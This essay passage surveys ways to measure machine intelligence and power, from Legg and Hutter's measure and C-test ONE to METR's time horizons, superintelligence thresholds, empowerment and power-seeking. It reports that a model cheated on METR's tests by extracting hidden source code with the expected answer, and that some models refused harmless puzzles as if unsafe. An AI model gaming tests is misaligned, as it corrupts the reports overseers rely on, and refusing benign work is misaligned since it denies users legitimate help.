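No program can find the shortest description of every object, so nobody can calculate K in general. This is partly why AIXI is impossible to run, and it also means that nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although nobody can check for every possible regularity. In practice they run many statistical tests and accept that a sequence that passes may still contain a hidden pattern. Testers could similarly estimate Υ from a large sample of environments. This defends the definition well, but it would not help much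 with a claim about a trillionfold difference. If testers sampled environments in proportion to their weights, they would need more than a trillion to show that a person scored below 10^−12.

A second objection is that the ranking depends on the reference machine. If we replace ours with one on which the pi box takes three bits to describe and the constant box takes ten, the specialist's score rises to 0.139 and the learner's falls to 0.071. The specialist then counts as about twice as intelligent as the learner, although neither agent has changed.

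Such changes are limited because one machine can run another's programs through a translator, so switching machines lengthens a shortest program by at most the length of the translator. But a 40-bit translator could change an environment's weight by a factor of a trillion. Legg and Hutter expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine is simple, though they admit that nobody has found an elegant way to choose one. In 2015, however, Jan Leike and Hutter showed that an unlucky or hostile choice of machine can make even AIXI behave very badly, and they called the measure entirely subjective.

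The third objection is that the measure ignores how much computing an agent uses. Legg and Hutter think it should. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. They would even accept an enormous table of prepared answers as intelligent if it did well in enough environments. This makes sense if we only want to know what a system can achieve, but it also means that an agent scores no higher for being faster, because agent and environment take turns and the environment does not change until the agent acts.

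Hernández-Orallo (2018) points out in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* that the speed of a response matters in many tasks. The ghosts in Pac-Man keep moving while the player thinks, and a reaction-time test measures little except speed. He proposes a framework in which the agent and the task can each act at any moment. A planetary system with slow connections between continents could lose points for its delays in that framework, but not in Legg and Hutter's.

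### Optimization power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposed a measure based on how small a target an agent can hit. We list the possible outcomes, rank them by how much the agent wants them, and find the fraction that are at least as good as the one it achieved. Its optimization power in bits is

log2(1 / fraction)

For example, only one code in a trillion opens a 12-digit combination lock. Someone who wants the lock open and succeeds has achieved a one-in-a-trillion outcome, which is about 40 bits, because 2^40 is about 1.1 trillion. Opening a second such lock takes the total to about 80 bits. The measure also has a true zero. An agent that ends up with the worst possible outcome has a power of zero bits, because all possible outcomes are at least as good as that one, so the fraction is 1.

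We can learn little from the number of bits about how the agent succeeded. If the lock gives no clues, a thief might need up to a trillion tries. If it clicks at each correct digit, 120 tries are enough, and someone who has found the code on a piece of paper needs only one. All three achieve 40 bits. For this reason Yudkowsky suggested measuring intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used.

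The result also depends on which outcomes we count as possible. A pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10^67 orders, so a child who sorts one into a particular order achieves 226 bits. That is much more than the thief achieves, but only because we compared the child with random shuffling. If we compared the child with other children asked to sort the cards, the same result might be worth one or two bits.

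### How efficiently a system learns

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles, was more concerned with what a system needs in order to become skilled. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, from 2019, he argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks. For each task, his formula is roughly

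difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

The numerator is larger when the task differs more from what the system has already encountered. Suppose two players with the same negligible prior knowledge reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after 10 matches and the other after 1,000. The first is about 100 times as efficient. A chess program that contains the best reply to every position needs no practice, but its prior knowledge makes the denominator enormous.

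Efficiency has a true zero and meaningful ratios, at least in principle. But it is hard to see how anything could learn a trillion times more efficiently than people do. A 20-year-old has been awake for about 400 million seconds, and a trillionth of that is 0.4 milliseconds. No system could learn a language from 0.4 milliseconds of speech unless most of the language was already built in, which would lower its score under Chollet's formula. Skills that people pick up from two or three examples leave even less room for improvement.

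Chollet's quantities also depend on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate them exactly. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) objects that the ARC tests don't actually use Chollet's formula. People designed most of the puzzles by hand and set their difficulty by how well other people solved them, so the tests still depend on human scores.

### Levin complexity and search

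Hernández-Orallo wants a puzzle's difficulty to come from the puzzle itself, so that testers can know how hard it is before anyone has solved it. To do this he uses a variant of Kolmogorov complexity that the computer scientist Leonid Levin introduced in 1973:

Kt = length of the program in bits + log2(number of steps it runs for)

The best description minimizes this total, so a very short program that runs for an enormous time no longer counts as simple. Unlike K, Kt is computable. Legg and Hutter had suggested it as a replacement for K in a practical version of their own measure.

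Levin complexity (Kt) is closely related to the work of finding a solution. A computer can search for one by trying every possible program and giving shorter programs a larger share of its time. To find a program of 20 bits that runs for 1,024 steps, it needs at most about 2^20 × 1,024 = 2^30 steps, or roughly a billion. The program's Kt is 30 bits, 20 for its length and 10 for the base-2 logarithm of its running time, so each additional bit doubles the search. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* likewise defines difficulty in general as the logarithm of the computing steps needed to find and check an acceptable solution.

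In 1998 Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado used this idea to create the C-test, in which people continue sequences of letters. The sequence a, d, g, j continues with m and has a complexity of 9. The harder sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x continues with g and has a complexity of 12. Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado rejected sequences with more than one reasonable answer, such as a, b, b, c, c, which could continue with c if the nth letter appears n times, or with d if every letter after a appears twice.

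Their reference machine was a very simple computer with no knowledge of the world, so it would have needed a long program to describe even something as familiar as the days of the week.

### C-test ONE

Hernández-Orallo's new version, C-test ONE, uses a language model as the reference machine, and its programs are descriptions in ordinary language. A description counts as more bits the lower the probability the model assigns to it, so one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 counts as ten bits. The model calculates this probability given the start of the sequence, so a description that the sequence already suggests counts as few bits. The number of steps is the number of tokens the model produces while working out the answer.

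An AI model called the composer writes the puzzles. For each one, it receives a theme, the number of facts the puzzle should require and the number of operations to perform on them. A second stage runs the composer's rule several times to check that it always produces the same sequence. The composer then writes shorter versions of the rule, along with rival rules that fit the beginning of the sequence but diverge later. If a rival is almost as simple as the best rule, the puzzle has to show more terms.

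Finally, the reference machine must certify the puzzle. It receives the opening terms with various hints, and the smallest hint that leads it to the correct continuation determines the difficulty. The models taking the test get the same terms without a hint and must give the next five.

For example, one puzzle takes its terms in turn from the Michelin star ratings, the basic tastes and the days of the week, restarting each list when it runs out. The sequence begins "1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday". The models are given 13 terms, which include only four tastes (sweet, sour, salty and bitter), and the next term is the fifth taste, umami. Without a hint, the reference machine returned to sweet after four tastes. With the hint "5 basic tastes", it succeeded using 1,184 tokens. The hint counts for 31.6 bits and the tokens for 10.2, so the difficulty is 41.8 bits, equivalent to a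 search of up to about four trillion steps. This figure is an upper bound, because an untried hint might need fewer bits. Even so, three of the 12 models in the study answered correctly every time.

The composer produced 151 puzzles, and 51 of them passed all the checks with the main reference machine, Qwen3-14B, a small model with about 14 billion parameters. Hernández-Orallo gave every puzzle to each of the 12 models three times and repeated the analysis with two other reference machines.

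| Reference machine | Certified puzzles | Correlation between difficulty and success | Hardest puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 51 | −0.79 | 380 bits |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 38 | −0.72 | 187 bits |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 | −0.53 | 190 bits |

The correlation of −0.79 means that models usually did worse on the puzzles that the formula rated as harder. This is strong evidence that a small model can predict what will be difficult for much stronger models, but weaker evidence for Levin's formula in particular. The formula's hint term alone, without the number of steps, gave −0.78, and the number of characters in the rule with the lowest formula value gave −0.70. Hernández-Orallo expects the number of steps to matter more in tasks that require much longer reasoning.

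A curve fitted to the results of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, puts its success rate below one in three for puzzles from 190 bits up to the hardest, at 380 bits. Hernández-Orallo calls this range the "supraintelligence window" because it leaves room to measure systems more capable than any in the study. However, the range contains only ten puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of them on most of its attempts and succeeded on 27% of attempts across all ten. With so few puzzles, its true success rate in this range could be anywhere from 3% to 56%.

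Some failures may also have had little to do with intelligence. Anthropic's models initially refused to answer certain puzzles, including eight of the ten hardest, apparently because the strange sequences triggered their safety filters. Another model answered many of these puzzles instead, and Hernández-Orallo counted the remaining refusals as failures. Treating them as missing answers left the correlation at −0.79.

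The puzzles are all sequences in English, and they depend mostly on Western culture. A person who has never heard of umami could fail the example above without being any less intelligent. Measured difficulty also depends partly on the reference machine. On the puzzles that Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning both certified, each machine's measure of difficulty predicted that machine's mistakes better than the other machine's measure did. Although human scores do not set the difficulties, human writing still influences them because the language models learned from it.

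### Evidence for a true zero

If C-test ONE has a true zero, abilities measured with different reference machines should be proportional, like temperatures in Kelvin and Rankine. If the zero differed between machines, converting a measurement from one to another would require adding a fixed amount as well as multiplying.

Hernández-Orallo defines a model's ability as the difficulty at which its fitted success rate is 50%. He compared the 12 models' abilities on each pair of reference machines and found fixed offsets between them of +7, +1 and −3 bits, all compatible with zero. Abilities measured with Qwen3-8B were about 1.46 times those measured with Qwen3-14B, because Qwen3-8B, the weaker machine, needs more bits to describe the same puzzles.

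This is encouraging, but far from proof. Two very weak models had abilities near zero on every machine, which helped keep the lines close to the origin. Without them, the results were still compatible with a common zero, but less precise. The fitted curves also included artificial data points that assumed complete success at zero bits. Leaving these out changed each ability by at most six bits and did not change the models' order. All three machines are language models trained on human text, so their results might agree more closely than those from very different machines would.

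### Twice the bits or 2^80 times the search

Even if the scale has a true zero, we can compare two systems' abilities in two ways. An ability of 160 bits is twice an ability of 80 bits. But each additional bit doubles the search, so puzzles at 160 bits need 2^80, or about 10^24, times as much search as puzzles at 80 bits. Both comparisons are correct. The first is more useful for comparing the complexity of the patterns that a system can find, and the second for comparing the work of finding them by blind search.

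The meaning of "a trillion times more intelligent" depends heavily on this choice. A trillion times as much search adds 40 bits, which would take a system from 160 bits to 200, a 25% increase. A trillion times as many bits would be 1.6 × 10^14 bits, so the hint for a single puzzle would fill 20 terabytes.

The ratio of bits is also more stable than the ratio of search effort. If we switch from Qwen3-14B to Qwen3-8B, abilities of 80 and 160 bits become about 117 and 234. The second is still twice the first, but the ratio of search effort rises from about 10^24 to about 10^35.

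The fitted curves put GPT-5.6 Sol at about 160 bits and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, at about 77. Measured by search effort, GPT-5.6 Sol is about 10^25 times as capable. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, as Genewein and colleagues assume, closing that gap by blind search would take about 25 years, yet both models came out in 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol cannot have used anywhere near 10^25 times as much compute as Flash-Lite, so most of its advantage must come from better guesses about which patterns to try.

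## Measures that compare machines with people and with humanity

Several researchers compare AI systems directly with people, because most people find it easier to picture a job that would keep a programmer busy all day than a puzzle with a difficulty of 160 bits. The comparison can be with one skilled worker, a large organisation or everyone alive, and this choice affects both what testers can measure and the scale's upper limit.

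### One skilled worker

METR's time horizon compares an AI with one worker at a time. As *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes, METR first timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks. The set now contains more than a hundred software tasks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* reports that each AI model attempts every task about eight times. METR then fits a curve to the successes and failures, which we can write as

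odds of success = (h / t)^s

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and s determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. (This is close to the Rasch model, with the logarithm of human working time as the difficulty.) Suppose h is four hours and s is 1. The model's odds of success are 4 to 1 (80%) on a one-hour task and 1 to 4 (20%) on a 16-hour task, so its 80% horizon is one hour. If s were 0.5 and h were still four hours, the 80% horizon would be only 15 minutes.

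In 2025 the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 was about 110 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The measure seems fairly stable when METR changes the tasks. In January 2026, METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a new set of tasks, and the results generally stayed within the earlier margins of error (METR, 2026).

The method stops working when a model can do almost every task in the set, because METR needs some failures to see where the curve falls. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of 12 hours with a margin of error from five to 66 hours. The previous leader's estimate was about six hours, so the new model could have been slightly worse or eleven times better. In May, METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure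 horizons above 16 hours.

Cheating can also make a model's horizon hard to estimate. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than it had from any other public model on the same test software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on whether METR counted such attempts as failures, counted them as successes or left them out.

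METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, an update that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

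Human completion times are harder to measure for longer tasks. METR can time an expert for a day, but timing a year-long task would take at least a year of somebody's work, and the new task set relies on estimates for its longest tasks. A 40-year career contains about 80,000 working hours. If horizons kept doubling every four months from 16 hours, they would reach that length in about four years, after which the tasks would be too long for one worker to finish in a career.

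### Whose hours, and on what work?

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's human timings come from a very small and biased sample of people working on unrealistic tasks. A biased sample doesn't necessarily distort comparisons between models. If METR's workers took twice as long as typical experts on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, and the ratio between any two models' horizons would stay the same. But if they were slow mainly on the longest tasks, perhaps because the code was unfamiliar, the trend would look steeper than it is.

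Data from real work support the objection about realism. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

We can turn these figures into rough time horizons by placing each group at the middle of its range and drawing METR's curve through the two points:

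| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The 80% horizons are especially uncertain because they lie well outside the data. Still, they agree with Naam's finding in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than popular forecasts predicted. He concludes that METR's chart is badly misleading about what AI can do now.

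It is misleading to take "16 hours" to mean any two days of office work. But the 50% horizon in OpenAI's data doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. OpenAI also estimated how long its tasks would take people, while METR timed many of its own, so their hours may not be equivalent. Even within OpenAI's data, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing code to run models for users. A claim that one system's horizon is "N times longer" therefore needs to include the success rate and the kind of work.

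### The whole population

Romero and colleagues use a much larger reference group, the population of the world. They give each problem a level based on p, the share of people who could solve it:

level = −log_B(p)

If B, the base of the logarithm, is 10, a problem that everyone can solve is at level 0, one that a tenth of people can solve is at level 1, and one that a thousandth can solve is at level 3. A problem that only one person in eight billion can solve is at level 9.9. The scale is meant to apply separately to 18 kinds of demand, such as attention, knowledge and quantitative reasoning, so a model would get a profile rather than a single score.

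Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world on these problems, so Romero and colleagues started from five existing sources, including the PISA tests for 15-year-olds, the TIMSS school tests in mathematics and science, and a short reasoning test from UK Biobank, a large health study. They gave language models a question, a description of the people who had answered it and their success rate, and asked the models to estimate the success rate for the whole world. They told the models to allow for differences in age, schooling, health and language, and for how much people forget after leaving school.

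To check this method, Romero and colleagues gave the models the results of one group, such as the younger participants in a test, and asked them to predict the results of all participants. On ICAR, a set of reasoning puzzles, the models' average error was three or four percentage points, compared with about seven points from assuming that everyone did as well as the group.

On TIMSS, the average error was 12 to 16 points. The models' predictions correlated with the true results at only about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the unadjusted group results, so the adjustments seem to have made the ranking of questions less accurate. The real task is much harder than either check because it requires extrapolating from schoolchildren in some countries to adults everywhere, including people who never went to school. Romero and colleagues expect better models and calibration to reduce the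 errors, but they would still need data from those people to confirm this.

They also compared their estimates with levels that a language model had assigned by reading the questions. If a base of 10 were right for every kind of demand, each step up would cut the share of successful people tenfold. The fitted bases were very different:

| Main demand | Fitted base | Share who succeed at level 5 |
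|---|---|---|
| Volume of material | 32 | 1 in 34 million |
| Attention | 17 | 1 in 1.4 million |
| Thinking about one's own thinking | 6.7 | 1 in 13,500 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 3,450 |
| Comprehension | About 1 | About the same as at level 1 |

The last column was calculated from the formula, not measured by testing millions of people. For problems about other people's minds, the success rate even rose with the assigned level, though Romero and colleagues attribute this to having few examples. A machine at level 5 in both attention and knowledge would therefore rank very differently among people on the two abilities unless testers corrected the levels first.

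Romero and colleagues call the corrected levels a ratio scale. They are right in one respect, because changing the base of the logarithm multiplies every level by the same constant. But a ratio scale also needs a fixed zero, and this one can shift when the population changes. Suppose two problems are at levels 1 and 2, and better schooling doubles the share of people who can solve each. The shares rise from 10% and 1% to 20% and 2%, and the levels fall to about 0.7 and 1.7. The second problem's level was twice the first's and is now about 2.4 times as high, although neither problem has changed.

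Like IQ scores, the levels measure how rare an ability is, not how much of it anyone has. The ability to solve a level 4 problem is 100 times rarer than the ability to solve a level 2 problem, but it does not follow from the formula that the level 4 problem takes twice as much ability.

A machine "a trillion times" beyond ordinary people on this scale would solve problems at level 12, which one person in a trillion could solve. We would need about 125 times as many people as are alive today to expect even one such person. We could imagine a larger population, as Bostrom did with MegaEarth, but we could not test what its most capable members could do.

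### Thirty thousand experts for ten years

People solve most very hard problems in organisations, where the most exceptional individual matters less. Genewein and colleagues base their threshold for superintelligence on such a group, made up of tens of thousands of experts with ten years and the technology of 2010.

The 2010 date is meant to keep the threshold fixed. Genewein and colleagues point out that people become more capable as their tools improve, and that a group with no limit on its technology could in principle build a superintelligence and let it solve the problem. Ten years with 2010 computers would not be enough to build one.

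Thirty thousand experts working for ten years put in 300,000 person-years, or 600 million hours at 2,000 hours a year. A superintelligence should need only about a tenth of the time, so it would do the work of at least 300,000 experts if the work divided perfectly. But by Amdahl's law, if just 1% of a job has to happen in sequence, 30,000 people finish it only about 100 times sooner than one person would. One expert would then need about 1,000 years to do what they do in ten. The same threshold could therefore represent about 1,000 expert-years of work on one problem and nearly 300,000 on another.

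No one could carry out the comparison as Genewein and colleagues describe it, since the experts would have to forget everything they had learned since 2010. At $200,000 a year for each expert, it would also cost $60 billion for a single problem, and a superintelligence has to outperform the experts on virtually all tasks.

Testers could run a cheaper, historical test by choosing a problem that a large field worked on between 2010 and 2020, training an AI only on material from before 2010, and comparing its results after a year with what the field achieved. The main difficulty would be keeping out later knowledge. Even the choice of problem could reveal some of it, since the testers would know which questions had turned out to have answers. A failure might also mean only that the AI had too little text to learn from or no access to a laboratory.

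Genewein and colleagues mention another definition, under which a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually as well alone as with the help of a large group of people. They prefer their main definition, partly because this one may set a much higher bar. This one would be easier to test, however, because testers need only run the system with and without the helpers. But a system might pass only because the testers organised the helpers poorly. Kim and colleagues found a similar problem with AI agents, where badly suited teams did worse than a single agent.

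### What "everyone combined" means

Tegmark's description of an AI smarter than all eight billion people combined goes further than any organisation. It has at least three possible meanings:

- **Summed labour**: the AI can do more work in total than everyone together.
- **Best member**: at every task, the AI does better than whoever is best at it.
- **Best organisation**: the AI does better than people could if they organised themselves as well as possible.

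Some imagined systems show how far apart these are. The copies in each case think at human speed.

| System | Summed labour | Best member | Best organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten billion copies of an AI as able as an average adult | Yes | No | No |
| One copy of an AI slightly better than the best person at everything | No | Yes | No |
| Both of these together | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ten billion copies of the better AI, well coordinated | Yes | Yes | Probably |

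The average copies could answer more letters than humanity, but might never prove a theorem that needs an exceptional mathematician. The single copy could prove the theorem, but would answer fewer letters than any large call centre. Together, the two systems would still have only one exceptional member, so they would struggle with a project that needed thousands of outstanding specialists at once. The last system might also fail if all its copies shared a blind spot.

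Genewein and colleagues use the best-organisation meaning for the large groups in their threshold, counting the best result such a group could hypothetically achieve, whether through one brilliant individual or a team of the ideal size. This is the most demanding of the three meanings, because an ideal organisation can always give a problem to its best member or, when a job divides easily, put everyone to work on it. It is also the furthest from what testers can observe, since humanity has never been organised as well as possible.

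Summed labour is the easiest measure to calculate, though the result depends on what we count. Roughly 3.6 billion people have jobs. If each works 2,000 hours a year, about 820 million copies of an average worker could match their hours by running day and night. A developer could therefore claim to have surpassed humanity's labour with a tenth as many copies as there are people, even if no copy were cleverer than an average worker.

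### When no human score is left

Some tests now have almost no room for better scores. One is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that the best score was about 5% when the test appeared in July 2025. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated.

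A saturated test shows that a system can reach the top score, but not how far its ability extends beyond that. Two models might both solve every problem, one barely and the other easily. Making the problems harder also makes it harder for people to get the answers right. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) describes a correction by Epoch AI that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

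Unsolved problems avoid this ceiling because nobody has to know the answer in advance. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, states that every zero of the zeta function, apart from those at the negative even integers, has a real part of 1/2. The function is closely connected to how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude.

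He wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later, the joint statement in Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. The Lean community and the people behind Mathlib, a library of proved theorems, had checked for several possible failures:

- **The wrong theorem**: two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly the statement in Mathlib, which experts had already vetted.
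- **Hidden assumptions**: Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).
- **A faulty checker**: several programs in different languages accepted the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

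This is very strong evidence that the hypothesis is true. The proof also covers a more general version for Dirichlet L-functions, but not every proposed generalisation.

Official recognition will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. In December, IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the institute had not decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize, because it had written the rules before anyone expected such help from AI. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understood the proof. The proof has about 17 million lines, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without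 a break.

### How much the Riemann proof measures

Measures based on human performance give little information about this achievement. Nobody had solved the problem before, so we have no human working time from which to calculate a time horizon. On the population scale, we can say only that the problem was beyond level 9.9.

It does not clearly pass Genewein and colleagues' threshold either, even for this one problem. If 1,000 mathematicians had worked on the hypothesis full time for all 167 years, they would have put in 167,000 person-years, a little over half of the 300,000 that 30,000 experts put in over ten years. The real total was surely far smaller. Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* reports that Brian Conrey, a specialist on the hypothesis, told AFP he doubted any human was about to find this proof. But he also expected simpler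 proofs to exist, and a large organised effort might have found one.

A person and a machine also produced the result together. In NDTV's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims AI Helped Solve 167-Year-Old Math Puzzle*, Alpöge says that he guided the work to the right setting and that Claude then went beyond his expertise. Anthropic had reported in August that an earlier attempt produced a new related result but could not resolve the hypothesis. Either Alpöge's guidance or a better model could explain the different outcome, and nobody has published a comparison that separates their effects.

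In ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), Wang draws a much broader conclusion from the proof, that AI models will clearly be intelligent enough to automate all AI research. He calls the discovery of the atomic bomb "a homework problem compared to the Riemann Hypothesis" and argues that AI research is also much less intellectually demanding.

This argument assumes that problems have a single order of difficulty, so that anyone who can solve the hardest can solve the rest. METR's results, which came out on the same day as the proof, are evidence against that. Designing a useful AI evaluation is presumably far easier for people than proving the Riemann hypothesis, yet METR's staff judged every AI-designed evaluation useless. METR tested public models, while Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, so a stronger model might have done better. But a developer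 can train a model on millions of mathematical attempts because a computer can check each one, and no computer can yet check whether an evaluation will be useful to researchers.

Automatic checking allows one comparison that needs no human score. Testers could give two systems the same unsolved problem and measure how much computing each uses before a checker accepts its proof. Computing has a true zero and a clear unit, so it would be meaningful to say that one system needed a thousandth as much as the other. The ratio would compare only the resources used, though, and a company that measured them in dollars or energy could also improve it by buying a better chip.

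## Measuring power over outcomes

Intelligence is the ability to find good actions, whereas power is the range of outcomes an agent can bring about. An agent can have a great deal of one and very little of the other. For example, an AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis without gaining control of anything.

Imagine a system that reasons better than any person about every subject. It runs in a data centre that draws one gigawatt, but it has no network connection and nobody reads its output. All it can do is write notes of up to 1,000 bits in its own memory. Now imagine a simple program that controls a country's electricity grid. It cannot play chess or write a letter, but it has ten switches, each of which can cut off a region, and the grid carries 50 gigawatts. The sealed system is far more intelligent, yet only the grid program can stop the trains. A good measure of power should therefore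 rank the grid program higher. (Yudkowsky's optimization power would not be enough, since it rates the outcome an agent achieved, and an agent can have power that it never uses.)

### Energy and money

In 1964 the Soviet astrophysicist Nikolai Kardashev proposed ranking civilisations by how much energy they use. Roughly, a Type I civilisation uses as much as reaches its planet from its star, a Type II as much as the star produces, and a Type III as much as a galaxy produces. Carl Sagan later turned these types into a continuous scale. According to *2060* (2022), he set Type I at 10^16 watts, Type II at 10^26 and Type III at 10^36, which gives the formula

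K = (log10 P − 6) / 10

Here P is the power in watts. Humanity uses about 1.9×10^13 watts, so its K is about 0.73. Sagan put it at "something like Type 0.7" in 1973, and *Kardashev's Classification at 50+* (2016) calculates 0.72 for 2012. K has changed slowly partly because the scale is logarithmic, so each increase of 0.1 means ten times as much power. Humanity would need about 530 times its present power to reach Type I.

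*The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) projects that this will happen around the year 2500 if energy use keeps growing as it has since 1975. Such projections are unreliable. Kardashev assumed growth of 1% a year, which put Type II about 3,200 years away, but *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) finds that six decades of data differ substantially from his model.

The scale also ignores what a civilisation does with its energy. *Kardashev's Conundrum* points out that a civilisation that wastes its energy ranks as high as one that uses the same amount for sophisticated computation. A less efficient computer would even raise a civilisation's rating more than an efficient one doing the same work. The computer described earlier, with the capacity of a trillion brains, would raise humanity from 0.73 to 0.92 if it used today's chips, but only to 0.76 if its chips were as efficient as the brain.

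Sagan's formula gives the imaginary sealed system a score of 0.30 and the imaginary grid program 0.47. This ranks them correctly, but only because we made the sealed system fairly small. If it drew 100 gigawatts, it would score 0.50, more than the grid program, and still be unable to affect anything outside.

Economic output, the market value of what an agent produces, avoids this mistake because the sealed system sells nothing, but it can greatly understate power. If electricity sales make up 2% of a country's economy, whoever can switch off the supply has power over much more than 2%, since most other businesses would have to close. Output also depends on prices. If AI made legal advice 1,000 times cheaper and people bought 100 times as much of it, spending on legal advice would fall by nine-tenths. Economists can correct for falling prices, though this is difficult for new products. The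 power to pass a law or threaten an invasion has no market price.

### Empowerment

A person with no plans to open a bottle of wine would still usually rather own a corkscrew than not. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use this example to introduce a measure of how many options an agent has, whatever it wants to do with them. Empowerment is the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can reliably send into its own later observations:

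empowerment = max I(A; S)

A is the agent's action or sequence of actions, and S is what its sensors register afterwards. I(A; S) is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and "max" means that we choose actions in the proportions that maximize this quantity. If each action always has the same result, the formula gives the base-2 logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can reach.

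For example, suppose a robot on a tiled floor can step in four directions or stay where it is. It has 3,125 possible sequences of five moves, but on an open floor they lead to only 61 tiles, so its empowerment is log2 61, or 5.9 bits. In a narrow corridor it can reach 11 tiles, so its empowerment is 3.5 bits. If somebody walls it in on a single tile, its empowerment is zero, which Salge and colleagues regard as equivalent to death.

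Empowerment therefore has a true zero, but it wrongly ranks the sealed system above the grid program. The grid program's ten switches have 1,024 possible settings, so its empowerment is ten bits. The sealed system can write and read back any 1,000-bit note, so its empowerment is 1,000 bits if we count its memory as part of its world. The measure also covers only influence that the agent can sense. If the grid program had no meters to detect whether the power was on, its empowerment would be zero even if it blacked out cities.

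Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, explain what is missing. They compare empowerment with a measure that Heitzig and a colleague based on goals:

individual power = log2 Σ C(g)^ζ

C(g) is the probability that a person would achieve the goal g if they pursued it, and the sum covers all the goals they might have. An exponent ζ (zeta) above 1 gives more weight to reliability. If ζ is 2, a goal the person is certain to achieve counts as 1, while two goals with a 50% chance each count as only 1/4 each.

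Suppose someone might want any of eight meals, and a machine has a working button for each. Their individual power is log2 8, or 3. A panel of 100 lights with separate switches would give them 100 bits of empowerment but none of the meals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an assistant built to maximise a person's empowerment can choose something like the panel over the meal machine. They also consider a machine rewired so that every button delivers the wrong meal. An observer could still work out from each meal which one the person had wanted, but the person never gets the right one.

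These are extreme cases, but the measures also disagree in ordinary ones. In simulations of random environments, information-based and goal-based scores were correlated, but they ranked the same situation best only about half the time.

### Averaging over many goals

A better-known measure based on goals comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define power as an agent's average ability to achieve a wide range of goals. A goal is a reward function, which gives a number to every possible state of the world. For each goal, we work out how well a perfect agent could do from its current state, then average the results:

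POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here, s is the current state and R(s) is the reward for being in it. V(s) is the total reward a perfect agent would collect from there on, with each step's reward counting γ times as much as the one before, where γ (gamma) is between 0 and 1. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward the agent gets just for starting there. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

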